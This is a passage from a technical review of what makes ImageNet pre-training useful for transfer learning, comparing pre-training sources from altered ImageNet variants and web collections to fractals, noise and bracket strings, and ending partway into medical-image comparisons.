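Huh and colleagues trained AlexNet from random weights on many altered versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned each resulting network on other tasks. These included detecting 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, scored by mean average precision, and classifying scenes in the SUN dataset into 397 categories, scored by accuracy.

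| Pre-training data | Object detection | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| All of ImageNet, relabelled with 127 coarse classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 images each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 500 classes, 1,000 images each | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 classes, 250 images each | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| 250 classes, 1,000 images each | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| 1,000 classes, 125 images each | 49.8 | 42.3 |
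| 125 classes, 1,000 images each | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| None (random initialisation) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

With 500 images per class, which is about 39% of the photographs, the network kept

$$\frac{57.0-41.3}{58.3-41.3}=\frac{15.7}{17.0}\approx 92\%$$

of the detection gain and 85% of the scene gain. With about a tenth of the photographs, it kept roughly half of the detection gain and 40% of the scene gain. So the last few hundred thousand photographs add little, but the number of photographs is far from irrelevant. These shares are approximate, because Huh and colleagues took the scores for random initialisation from two other studies.

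Huh and colleagues merged classes using WordNet, which changed the labels but not the photographs. With 486 classes, detection fell by 1.7 points and scene accuracy by 0.8, while the score for recognising human actions rose by 0.6. With 127 classes, the network no longer had to distinguish breeds of dog, yet it kept 84% of the detection gain and 79% of the scene gain. Huh and colleagues conclude that fine distinctions are only marginally helpful, which seems slightly too strong, since about a fifth of the gain disappeared without them.

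For a fixed number of photographs, the number of classes they came from made almost no difference. The largest gap in the table is 2.3 points, for detection with 250,000 photographs. Even this gap is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports 54.6 for what appears to be the same network that scores 52.5 here.

### Why so little was lost

One reason is that a network trained on coarse labels also learns fine distinctions. Huh and colleagues tested the network trained on 127 classes on finer classes it had not been trained to separate, such as macaques within the broader class of monkeys. They classified each photograph by its nearest neighbours, using the responses of the network's last layer. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine labels. This is probably because the members of a broad class look so different that the network needs several features to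 recognise them all, and those features also tell the members apart.

Fine-tuning also hides differences between sources. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured this with small networks that had to learn 5 or 20 new classes from one, five or ten labelled images of each. They pre-trained each network on one of eight datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to handwriting, musical notation and medical scans. In one experiment they grouped the source images by appearance into 5 to 1,000 classes instead of using the original labels.

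With ten target images per class and no further training, the best number of groups beat the worst by 18.34 percentage points. After the network trained on those same images, the difference was 1.84 points. Huh and colleagues fine-tuned on far larger target datasets, so it is unsurprising that they found only small effects of class count.

In the 2026 study, pre-training worked almost as well without real labels. Pre-training with true labels on a different kind of image from the target raised accuracy by an average of 27.97 points after adaptation to the target. The gain was 27.71 points when each source image was treated as its own class, with distorted copies as examples. These results are for images of only 40 by 40 pixels, which have less fine detail to learn.

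Huh and colleagues also speculate that AlexNet may have had too little capacity to benefit from all of ImageNet, and that their target tasks may have been too similar to ImageNet to test how general the features were. They suggested testing with one target image per class, or with no fine-tuning at all. Later work has largely confirmed that differences between pre-training sources appear under these conditions.

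### Adding unrelated classes

Pre-training helps even when the photographs don't include the target task's object classes. When Huh and colleagues removed every ImageNet class that overlapped with PASCAL's 20, leaving 771, the detection score fell only from 58.3 to 57.8. Pre-training on Places, a collection of scene photographs, scored clearly lower, at 53.8, but still gave about three-quarters of the gain from ImageNet.

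They also tested whether adding classes always helps. They split ImageNet's classes into two sets, pre-trained one network on a single set and another on both, and compared them on the classes of the single set. With a random split, the network trained on both sets did better, presumably because learning to recognize poodles helps it recognize huskies. But when they kept related classes together, so that one set held mostly objects and the other mostly living things, the network trained on both sets did worse, at least when they retrained only its last layer.

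This comparison favours the network trained on a single set, which could use all its capacity for the classes in the test. When the team retrained every layer for much longer, the photographs of living things did improve performance on the set of objects, but not the reverse. Huh and colleagues suggest this is because photographs of buildings and clothing often contain people, while photographs of animals rarely contain the objects in the other set.

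Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, provide a mathematical account of why unrelated classes may fail to help. They analyse a network with two layers after a single training step. For two classes, let each row of $X$ be a training image, and let $y$ be $+1$ for images of one class and $-1$ for images of the other. What the first layer learns depends mainly on one direction,

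$$\beta=\frac1n X^{\mathsf T}y$$

where $n$ is the number of images. If the classes are equally large, this is half the difference between their average images.

The network's response to a new image $x$ is then approximately its original random response plus a learned part that depends on $x$ only through $\beta\cdot x$. The learned part is therefore the same for any two images with the same value of $\beta\cdot x$. A direction that separates lorries from buses may be nearly useless for separating two breeds of dog. With more classes, each pair of classes has its own direction, and an additional pair helps only if the target images differ along its direction.

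The theory covers only frozen features in a very simple network, but Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with ordinary networks on photographs of subjects such as cars and birds. Training on related classes improved how well unseen classes separated, while training on dissimilar ones did not. Unrelated data can also do harm, as it did in the 2016 experiment. Jain, Salman and colleagues also point to evidence that removing part of the source dataset can improve transfer, in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2023).

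### Seven collections of web images

Huh and colleagues took all their altered datasets except Places from ImageNet. In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning* (2023), Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues compared seven collections of captioned images from different parts of the web, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. In the main comparison, they pre-trained a ResNet-50 on roughly 2.7 million images from each collection.

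The team trained most of these networks with CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar outputs. They also used SimCLR, which needs no text and trains a network to give similar outputs for two distorted copies of one picture. They trained other networks with ordinary supervised learning on ImageNet. Altogether, they trained more than 4,000 networks.

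They fine-tuned on nine targets, using 1, 5, 10 or 20 images per class or the full training set. The next table gives accuracy after full fine-tuning, with targets ordered by the number of training images per class.

| Target | Images per class | Random initialisation (%) | Worst source (%) | Best source (%) | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 30 | 55.32 | 82.38 | 86.88 | 4.50 |
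| DTD (textures) | 40 | 44.62 | 61.06 | 68.56 | 7.50 |
| Pets | 100 | 67.96 | 83.15 | 87.84 | 4.69 |
| Clipart | 100 | 55.20 | 68.98 | 72.38 | 3.40 |
| Real photographs | 350 | 77.76 | 81.87 | 82.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 72.82 | 81.62 | 83.71 | 2.09 |
| Camera traps | 940 | 89.10 | 98.85 | 98.91 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 1,700 | 58.50 | 70.72 | 72.79 | 2.07 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 3,400 | 70.30 | 87.05 | 87.57 | 0.52 |
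| Average | – | 65.73 | 79.52 | 82.39 | 2.87 |

Even the worst pre-training source raised accuracy by 13.8 points on average, and choosing the best one added only 2.9 more. The choice of source mattered most for the four target datasets with 100 or fewer images per class. Entezari and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings that did best on the test images, which makes all the scores somewhat too high but could hardly explain a 13.8-point gain.

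The targets in the table differ in much more than their number of images, so varying the number of images within each target is a better test. It gave the same result. With 1 to 20 images per class, accuracy differed noticeably between sources, and the differences shrank as the team added target images. The paper's summary measure divides the gap between the best and worst source by the best accuracy, so it exaggerates differences when accuracy is low, as the relative gain does in the shuffling experiments. But the absolute gap also shrank, with both SimCLR and CLIP.

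Some of the differences are easy to explain by what each source contains. Shutterstock was the best source for textures, and its captions often contain "pattern" and "texture". The Reddit collection did best on pets, and "cat" and "dog" are among its most common words. Wikipedia's images, with captions about churches, stations and maps, usually transferred worst.

### What careful labelling is worth

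Web images are easy to collect but noisier than ImageNet, which is small and carefully labelled. Entezari and colleagues first compared the two sources at similar sizes. A network trained with CLIP on about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and their original Flickr captions transferred better than one trained on half a million images from LAION, a very large collection of web pictures, and about as well as one trained on a million LAION images.

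Replacing the Flickr captions with a template ("a photo of a" followed by the class name) and using all 1.2 million photographs greatly improved transfer. Ordinary supervised training on the same photographs transferred even better on five of the six targets in this comparison. Clean descriptions therefore matter a good deal in CLIP training, although the switch also more than doubled the number of photographs.

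The team then tried to make up for the noise by using more images. Pre-training on 15 million LAION images was enough to beat ImageNet on CIFAR-100, but it took 2 billion to do so on textures, clipart and real photographs. Even 2 billion were not enough on Caltech-101 and Pets, though Pets shares most of its breeds with ImageNet.

The paper expresses these amounts as 15 and 2,000 times more data. These ratios don't show how many web photographs are needed to match one ImageNet photograph, because the network trained on 2 billion images was a vision transformer and the others were ResNet-50s. The training methods also differed, since the LAION networks learned from captions and the best ImageNet networks learned from class labels. In a cleaner comparison, which used the same network and method, 2.7 million LAION images transferred about as well as 15 million from Flickr.

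More pre-training data does not help every target. Fang and colleagues held the architecture fixed and replaced ImageNet weights with CLIP weights, which come from a much larger and more varied source. This improved results on camera-trap, protein and cassava images, but not consistently on their three other specialist datasets. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* studied more than 4,800 networks pre-trained on 14 million or 303 million images and also found that no single network suited all its targets.

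### Larger sources and newer networks

The most thorough recent comparison is FewTrans, a benchmark from Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. Each task has 2 to 15 classes with at most ten training images per class. Results on such small tasks depend heavily on which images are chosen. With one satellite image per class, the same network could score below 50% or above 80%. Luo and colleagues therefore averaged results across 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. They also combined predictions from a range of training settings, because ten images per class are too few to set some aside for choosing the best setting.

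| Network | Source images | Average (%) | Satellite (%) | Fungi (%) | Aircraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 68.9 | 84.1 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| MAE-base | 1.3 million | 77.4 | 88.1 | 62.1 | 52.3 |
| iBOT-ViT-base | 1.3 million | 78.0 | 89.1 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million | 79.5 | 87.0 | 67.9 | 57.5 |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 82.8 | 87.0 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 85.3 | 87.7 | 74.9 | 70.3 |
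| CLIP-base | 400 million | 82.7 | 88.5 | 54.8 | 78.8 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the size of the pre-training dataset matters. Apart from ResNet-50, the networks pre-trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes all averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%, whatever their design and training method. Every network pre-trained on a larger dataset did better.

Dataset size is probably part of the explanation, but we cannot isolate its effect from the table. ResNet-50 scored 9.1 points below iBOT with the same photographs, a larger gap than the 7.3 points between iBOT and DINOv2-base. Luo and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's low score to its older training recipe, so design and recipe can matter as much as a hundredfold increase in data. The fairest comparison is between iBOT and DINOv2-base, which are both base-sized vision transformers trained without labels, though their training methods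 differ. Network size does not explain the larger source's advantage, because DINOv2-small also beat every base-sized network pre-trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

CLIP does not fit a simple ordering by size either. Its 82.7% comes partly from its text network, which holds some information about the class names. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the image network alone, it averaged 81.0%, below both DINOv2 networks, although CLIP's pre-training source was nearly three times as large. On fungi it reached 58.9%, slightly worse than the better ImageNet networks.

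The benefit of a larger source also varied between targets. From iBOT to DINOv2-base, accuracy rose by 14.1 points on fungi and 13.6 on aircraft, two tasks that require telling similar things apart, but fell by 1.4 points on satellite images. A larger collection is more likely to include many mushroom species, but it may add little that helps with satellite images.

### Similar sources or varied ones

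Pre-training on images that resemble the target seems natural. In the few-shot experiments, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that the best outside dataset beat the worst by 11.2 points on average. Pre-training on other classes from the target dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 points before adaptation, compared with 23.75 points for an average outside dataset.

ImageNet often works better, though, than a source that resembles the target images but is smaller or less varied than ImageNet. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026), ImageNet weights worked better for sonar images than weights from radar or ultrasound images, which look more like sonar. The researchers suspect that ImageNet's size and diversity are the reason. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for wildlife pictures,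 but the medical study *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) found an advantage for sources that matched the target.

Nobody has a simple measure that predicts which source will work best. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tried many, including brightness, number of images per class and overlap in a network's responses, but none on its own had a correlation above 0.37 with the accuracy gain. A weighted combination reached 0.75, and the source it ranked first was typically 1.4 points worse than the best. They selected that combination for its correlation with measured gains, so it may do less well on new datasets. Ning and Braza (2026), in *TLDChoiceNet*, found a much closer link between pixel statistics and transfer, but they used one target dataset and a toy network.

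### Late features and scarce target images

The small effect of classes and labels fits the idea that the benefit comes from general features or data statistics, but it doesn't show that these are in the early layers. Late features can evidently survive a large change of labels too. In Huh and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test, last-layer responses from a network trained on coarse classes still separated classes it had never been trained to distinguish.

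Weight scale alone does not explain these results well. Pre-training on a tenth of ImageNet should be enough to give the weights a workable scale, yet the network lost about half of its detection gain. Scale also doesn't readily explain why Reddit was the best source for pets and Shutterstock the best for textures.

The source has a stronger effect when target images are scarce, which suggests that late features matter there. Yosinski and colleagues found that late layers depend more on the source classes than early layers do. Training on thousands of target images can replace late features that don't suit the task, but with five images per class the network has to rely mostly on its pre-trained ones. Consistent with this, when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-block transformer on a few images, the weights and responses of the last four blocks changed most, which suggests that these blocks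 most needed adapting.

The evidence is indirect, because almost any difference between starting weights might fade with enough further training. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) kept ImageNet as the source and varied only the training method. Networks trained to fill in hidden patches tended to transfer worse than those trained on labels, but this gap also narrowed as the target datasets grew. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would join the early layers of a network trained on one source to the late layers of a network trained on another, then fine-tune the result on a few images per class.

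## Pre-training without photographs: one image, fractals and strings of brackets

If ImageNet's benefit comes from generic early features or simple image statistics, a network should be able to get it from data that is much easier to collect than 1.28 million labelled photographs. Researchers have pre-trained networks on a single photograph, structured noise, computer-drawn fractals and strings of brackets. In the studies that measured individual layers, the image-like substitutes produced good early layers and weaker late ones. After fine-tuning, though, some of these substitutes came close to ImageNet's scores. Brackets helped less, and mainly through the late layers.

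### A million crops of one photograph

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, replaced ImageNet with one picture of 2,560 by 1,920 pixels. They cut random patches from it, some as small as a thousandth of its area, and rotated, flipped and recoloured them to make as many training images as ImageNet has.

The patches have no labels, so the team used training methods that don't need them. One of these, DeepCluster, alternates between grouping images that the network responds to similarly and training the network to predict each image's group. To test each layer of the resulting AlexNet, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on that layer's responses to ImageNet photographs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

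| Pre-training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| One photograph, DeepCluster | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| All of ImageNet, DeepCluster | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| All of ImageNet, with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

At layer 1, training on the single photograph closes the whole gap between random weights and labelled ImageNet. It closes 75% of the gap at layer 2 and only 19% by layer 5. At layer 2, the photograph matches the unlabelled methods, but labelled ImageNet scores 4.8 points higher. Asano and colleagues' conclusion that one image can teach the first few layers as well as millions of labelled images therefore holds for layer 1 but not for layer 2. The figures for labelled and random networks come from an earlier study with a slightly different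 set-up, so small differences mean little.

Freezing the first two layers and training the rest on labelled ImageNet gives a similar result. Accuracy was 42.6% with random frozen layers, 52.5% with frozen layers trained on one photograph, and 59.4% for an ordinary fully trained network. Yosinski and colleagues had frozen two layers trained on other ImageNet classes without losing accuracy, so the 6.9-point gap is probably due to something the layers didn't learn from one photograph.

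Much of what the network learned came from the distortions rather than the picture. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, Asano and colleagues trained on undistorted copies of one image and got features barely better than random ones. Varying the scale of the patches added at least ten points at every depth. A picture of mostly sky and sea worked almost as well as a more crowded one. The early layers therefore seem to need edges at many sizes and angles, which a program can produce from almost any picture.

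### Noise with the statistics of photographs

In photographs, coarse variations in brightness are strong and fine ones are weak. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, built this regularity into random images. They gave the pattern with horizontal frequency $f_x$ and vertical frequency $f_y$ a strength of

$$\frac{1}{|f_x|^a+|f_y|^b}$$

with $a$ and $b$ drawn at random between 0.5 and 3.5 for each image. This is a data statistic in the strict sense, since it fixes how strongly nearby pixels vary together. A richer version also imitated the colours of natural images and the way their edges are sparse.

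The team also used "dead leaves" images, which consist of overlapping coloured shapes that cover the canvas. They took other pictures from an image generator with random weights, after adjusting its filters to produce lines and edges.

They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on 1.3 million images from each source, without labels, and then trained a classifier on its frozen features.

| Pre-training images | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
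|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.50 |
| Places photographs | 55.59 |
| Four synthetic sources combined | 40.06 |
| Untrained generator with oriented lines | 38.12 |
| Noise with natural frequencies, colours and edges | 35.28 |
| Fractals | 23.86 |
| Dead leaves | 20.00 |
| None (random weights) | 4.36 |

Pre-training on noise that matches a few simple statistics of photographs closes 49% of the gap between random weights and ImageNet pre-training, and the combined sources close 57%. This is some of the most direct evidence that data statistics can produce useful features. It also shows their limits, because even photographs of scenes close 81%.

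The test favours ImageNet because the target images come from ImageNet. The researchers also tested a smaller network on medical and aerial images and on tasks that involve judging shapes or distances. On these, pre-training on synthetic images worked about as well as pre-training on real photographs.

Baradad and colleagues found that image sources did better when they covered more of ImageNet's variety, even if many of their images looked nothing like photographs. Rendered scenes from games and simulators looked natural but varied too little to be good sources.

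Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, tried to turn this into a single measurement. They used a model of ImageNet photographs to estimate the probability $p(x)$ of each image $x$, and defined its energy as

$$E(x)=-\log p(x)$$

Simple scenes have low energy and dense textures have high energy. The researchers measured how far the spread of energies in a synthetic dataset was from that in real photographs. Across nine sources, a vision transformer's frozen features tended to be better when the match was closer. The rank correlation between mismatch and accuracy was −0.87.

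That result partly depends on which sources they chose. Several of the best were image generators that had been trained on photographs. Across 14 sources like those Baradad and colleagues used, the same correlation is only about −0.26, although it is stronger within each family of images. Choi and colleagues also propose selecting synthetic images to match the energies of real ones, but they have not yet pre-trained networks on the selected sets.

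### Fractals as classes

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, used images with no photographic texture at all. A fractal here is the trail of a moving point. At each step, the program picks one of a few fixed rules at random and applies it to the point's position $x_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=A_i\,x_t+b_i$$

where the matrix $A_i$ stretches and turns and $b_i$ shifts. After many thousands of steps, the points trace a shape that may look like a fern or a snowflake. Each set of rules defines a class, and small changes to the rules give different images of that class, so the labels cost nothing.

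The team pre-trained a ResNet-50 on either 1,000 or 10,000 such classes and fine-tuned all its layers. The next table compares the larger set with ImageNet.

| Target | Random (%) | Fractals (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 58.9 | 73.6 | 85.8 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 49.9 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 1.1 | 29.2 | 17.5 |

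On the two CIFAR datasets, pre-training on fractals gives about 70% of the gain from pre-training on ImageNet. It gives better results than ImageNet on handwritten characters, which are line drawings much like the fractals. However, the network trained from random weights scored 1.1% on the characters, which suggests that the training settings were poor for that task. The settings may have been poor for other tasks too, because every pre-trained network did worse than the randomly initialised one when ImageNet was the target.

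Fractals did far better here than in the test by Baradad and colleagues, where they closed only 31% of the gap. The main difference is that Kataoka and colleagues fine-tuned the network, while Baradad and colleagues froze it. Fine-tuning on the target images can correct features that the network learned badly from the substitute images, much as it hid the differences between photographic sources.

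To see which layers needed retraining, Kataoka and colleagues froze the fractal network up to various depths and trained the rest on CIFAR-100. After pre-training on the 1,000-class fractal set, full fine-tuning gave 75.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 72.2% with the first layer frozen, 72.0% with the first block frozen as well, and 68.0% with two blocks frozen, still above the 62.7% from random weights. It fell to 56.2% with three blocks frozen and to 24.7% with all four. The team did not run the same test on an ImageNet network, so some of this drop may come from freezing layers rather than from pre-training on fractals.

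The first-layer filters also looked clearly different from those of networks trained on photographs. An early layer can therefore help without containing the filters learned from ImageNet, which is consistent with the finding that small retinal networks did well after losing some of their Gabor filters.

### One fractal, slightly bent

Pre-training needs far fewer than a million fractals. In *Scaling Backwards*, Nakamura, Tadokoro and colleagues (2024) took one fractal and made 1,000 versions of it by adding small random numbers to its rules, with each version as its own class. People can't see most of the differences, but a vision transformer can learn to tell the versions apart.

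The team fine-tuned a small transformer, ViT-Tiny, on a range of targets. "One fractal" in the table means one original shape with its 1,000 variants.

| Pre-training | CIFAR-100 | Cars | PASCAL VOC | Retinopathy | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 62.1 | 13.7 | 56.2 | 66.9 | 74.4 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with labels | 76.9 | 57.3 | 73.8 | – | – |
| One fractal | 84.2 | 84.5 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 82.7 |
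| All of ImageNet, with labels | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

Pre-training on one fractal gives 94% of ImageNet's gain on CIFAR-100 but 75% on PASCAL VOC, whose objects are also common in ImageNet. On the two medical targets it gives 90% and 100%, so for retinas and stained tissue, the content of ImageNet's photographs added about a point at most in this network.

The transformer scored only 13.7% on cars when trained from random weights, which means it had hardly trained at all. Much of the gain from pre-training on either ImageNet or fractals therefore comes from making the transformer trainable, so the percentages above don't measure how much of ImageNet's useful knowledge a fractal contains. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that pre-training may be more about finding good initial weights than about discovering visual concepts.

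Pre-training does not always produce good initial weights, though. When the team replaced the fractal with an image of Gaussian noise and made classes by slightly changing the noise's mean and covariance, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.1%, about chance. The task was probably the cause, because fractals failed just as badly, at 1.2%, when the changes to their rules were 100 times smaller than usual, presumably because the network could no longer tell the classes apart. The noise result therefore may not contradict the faster memorisation that Yu and Guth got from random pixels.

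Nakamura and colleagues also compared frozen features at different depths. On CIFAR-100, features learned from one fractal beat those learned from labelled ImageNet after one, two and three layers of the transformer, but not deeper. Features learned from a single photograph had likewise matched those from ImageNet only near the input of AlexNet.

Rodriguez-Munoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, offer a reason for the weaker late features. They trained a network only on computer-generated images and classified photographs by looking up similar ones in a reference collection. It beat a network trained on Places by 8% on bird species and 15% on flowers, but trailed it by up to 10% on ImageNet. The network trained on generated images represented different parts of the same object dissimilarly. Noise and fractals apparently teach textures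 and shapes well enough, but a network can't learn from them that a wheel and a windscreen belong together.

### Learning to close brackets

These substitutes are all images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead pre-trained vision transformers on strings of brackets, such as ([]){}, in which every bracket closes in the right order. They used 64 kinds of bracket pair and hid half of the closing brackets. To fill in a missing one, the network has to keep track of which brackets are still open and which of those was opened last.

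The researchers bypassed the patch layer, which normally takes in the image, and represented each of the 128 symbols with a fixed random list of numbers. After the bracket stage, they replaced these lists with an ordinary patch layer with random weights and trained on photographs as usual, so only the transformer blocks carried over anything learned from the brackets.

This stage, called a procedural warm-up, used 3.8 million strings, equal to 1% of the training examples in the full ImageNet run. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-Base from 77.49% to 79.21%. A warmed-up network could also match the ordinary one after seeing 28% fewer image examples. In a later comparison with three runs per method, accuracy averaged 77.6% without the warm-up and 79.4% with it, so the improvement did not come from a single lucky run.

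The benefit depends on the order of the brackets. On CIFAR-100, a ViT-Tiny scored 68.52% when trained from random weights and 71.98% after the warm-up. When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each string, which keeps their frequencies but makes the task unsolvable, the score fell to 67.22%. Strings that repeated their first half gave 66.44%, and strings whose brackets all closed but could cross one another gave 70.11%.

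Brackets also beat fractals in this study. A fractal warm-up with the same number of examples reached 78.06% on ImageNet and lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 64.61%. The CIFAR-100 score was low partly because the team discarded the patch layer after the fractal stage too. Keeping it raised the score to 67.35%, still far below the 84.2% that a transformer of the same size reached after pre-training on one bent fractal. The two studies used different training settings, but the obvious explanation is that fractals need a much longer pre-training stage than the brief one that suits brackets.

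### The final third of the network

To find out which layers the benefit came from, the researchers kept the bracket-trained weights in only four of the 12 blocks and gave the other eight ordinary random weights. In separate tests, they kept the trained weights in all 12 blocks but shuffled them within each layer. The last column gives the share of the 3.46-point gain that remained.

| Weights from the bracket stage | CIFAR-100 (%) | Share of gain |
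|---|---|---|
| None | 68.52 | – |
| All 12 blocks | 71.98 | 100% |
| First four blocks only | 68.91 | 11% |
| Middle four blocks only | 70.19 | 48% |
| Final four blocks only | 71.66 | 91% |
| All blocks, attention weights shuffled | 70.57 | 59% |
| All blocks, other main weights shuffled | 70.71 | 63% |
| All blocks, all weights shuffled | 69.51 | 29% |

The final third of the network alone gives nearly all the benefit, while the first third gives almost none. By contrast, when a similar transformer used ImageNet weights for medical images, copying the early blocks gave most of the benefit.

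The shares for the three thirds do not add up to 100%:

$$\frac{0.39+1.67+3.14}{3.46}=\frac{5.20}{3.46}\approx150\%$$

The contributions of the three thirds must overlap, because the fully warmed-up network would have scored 73.72% if they simply added together. The middle and final blocks can apparently supply some of the same help, so each group adds less once the other has supplied it. The test therefore shows that the final third is nearly sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Keeping the first eight blocks and randomising the last four might also have preserved much of the gain.

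The shares are uncertain, too. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.27 points from random weights and 0.74 after the warm-up. The 0.32-point difference between the final third and the whole network is well within that range, and the first third's 0.39 points may be noise. The middle and final thirds differ by more, 1.47 points. Shinnick and colleagues place the benefit almost exclusively in the late layers, which is too strong, because the middle blocks alone keep about half of it.

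Shuffling all the weights, as Raghu and colleagues had done in medical networks, left about 29% of the gain, so the scale of the weights may explain a little of the benefit and their arrangement explains most of it. Shuffling only the attention weights, or only the other weights, left about 60%, so neither group alone accounts for all of the benefit.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in language models. After a small model was trained on brackets, its accuracy at recalling one item from a long list rose from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the training strings removed the benefit of this kind of pre-training, and shuffling the trained weights removed most of it. Rewarding a model for concentrating its attention on fewer items did not reproduce the effect.

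### A starting point without features

These results are hard to describe as feature reuse, because the bracket-trained blocks had never received an image. In the test of the final third, the blocks still helped even though their input came from eight random blocks instead of the ones they had trained with. The benefit probably came from something about how the blocks process any input, rather than from patterns they recognise.

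Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Core*, have some evidence of what that might be. They trained a small transformer on brackets and forced its ten middle blocks to share one set of weights, which left only about a million weights in total. They then built a ViT-Base with 85 million weights by repeating the shared block at every middle depth and tiling its weight tables to fill the larger ones:

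$$\widetilde W_{ij}=W_{(i\bmod m),\,(j\bmod n)}$$

where $W$ is a small table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. They rescaled the result so that its overall size matched that of the small table. No bracket training of the large network was necessary.

| Starting weights | ImageNet accuracy (%), three runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 77.6 ± 0.2 |
| Bracket warm-up | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Trockman and Kolter's attention formula | 79.5 ± 0.7 |
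| Tiled bracket weights | 79.8 ± 0.6 |

The ten middle blocks start out identical, so the method works without giving late blocks special weights. A good general-purpose block may help most late in the network.

Much of the benefit came from the attention weights that determine what information one patch passes to another once the network has computed which patches to attend to. With these weights, fewer patches developed unusually large internal values, which interfere with tasks that need a prediction for every part of the image. On one test of outlining objects without further training, the score rose from 32.3 to 42.9.

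The results in the last three rows of the table are too close to rank. On ImageNet, bracket training therefore helps about as much as the formula, which uses no training data. On CIFAR-100, bracket training did slightly better, 71.98% against 70.72%.

A useful starting point therefore does not have to lie in the early layers or contain the statistics of images. This is only weak evidence of where ImageNet's own benefit lies, because networks seem to learn something different from brackets than from photographs. Shinnick and colleagues trained a ViT-Base on brackets, then on all of ImageNet, and finally on CIFAR-100, where it scored 89.20%, compared with 87.54% without the brackets. If brackets only gave the network an early start on what it learns from photographs, this advantage should have disappeared by the end of ImageNet training. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two easier datasets, the difference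 was only about 0.1 points.

Pre-training on brackets also helps much less than pre-training on ImageNet. Brackets added 3.5 points to a ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, while labelled ImageNet photographs added 23.4 to the same kind of network in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments. Even allowing for the weaker baseline in those experiments, most of ImageNet's benefit must come from something that brackets lack, and that part of the benefit could be in different layers.

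## Recent trials on distant images: industrial X-rays, embryos and camera traps

The explanations for ImageNet's benefit imply different results on images unlike everyday photographs. If pre-training helps mainly through the scale of the weights, the choice of pre-training dataset should hardly matter. If it helps through general features such as edge detectors, ImageNet should still be useful for X-rays or embryos. If features from later layers matter too, a dataset that resembles the target images should work better, provided it is large and varied enough.

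Several recent studies have compared starting weights on images unlike those in ImageNet. Most were designed to find good weights for a particular task rather than to explain why those weights work, so they lack some of the controls an explanation needs. One reports 27.1% accuracy with ImageNet weights and 45.7% from scratch, but the conditions of the comparison make it much weaker evidence that pre-training can do serious harm than it first appears.

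### Radiology scans as the source

RadImageNet is a collection of radiology images about as large as ImageNet. Its creators reported in 2022 that pre-training on it worked better than pre-training on ImageNet for radiology tasks. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, repeated some of those experiments, added four datasets, and mostly found the opposite. They trained every layer of a ResNet-50 from three starting points. The scores are AUCs in per cent, averaged over five splits of the data.

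| Target | Images | Random | RadImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 480 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 85.2 | 91.0 | 94.3 |
| Mammograms | 3,568 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Knee MR scans | 5,222 | 93.2 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 5,856 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
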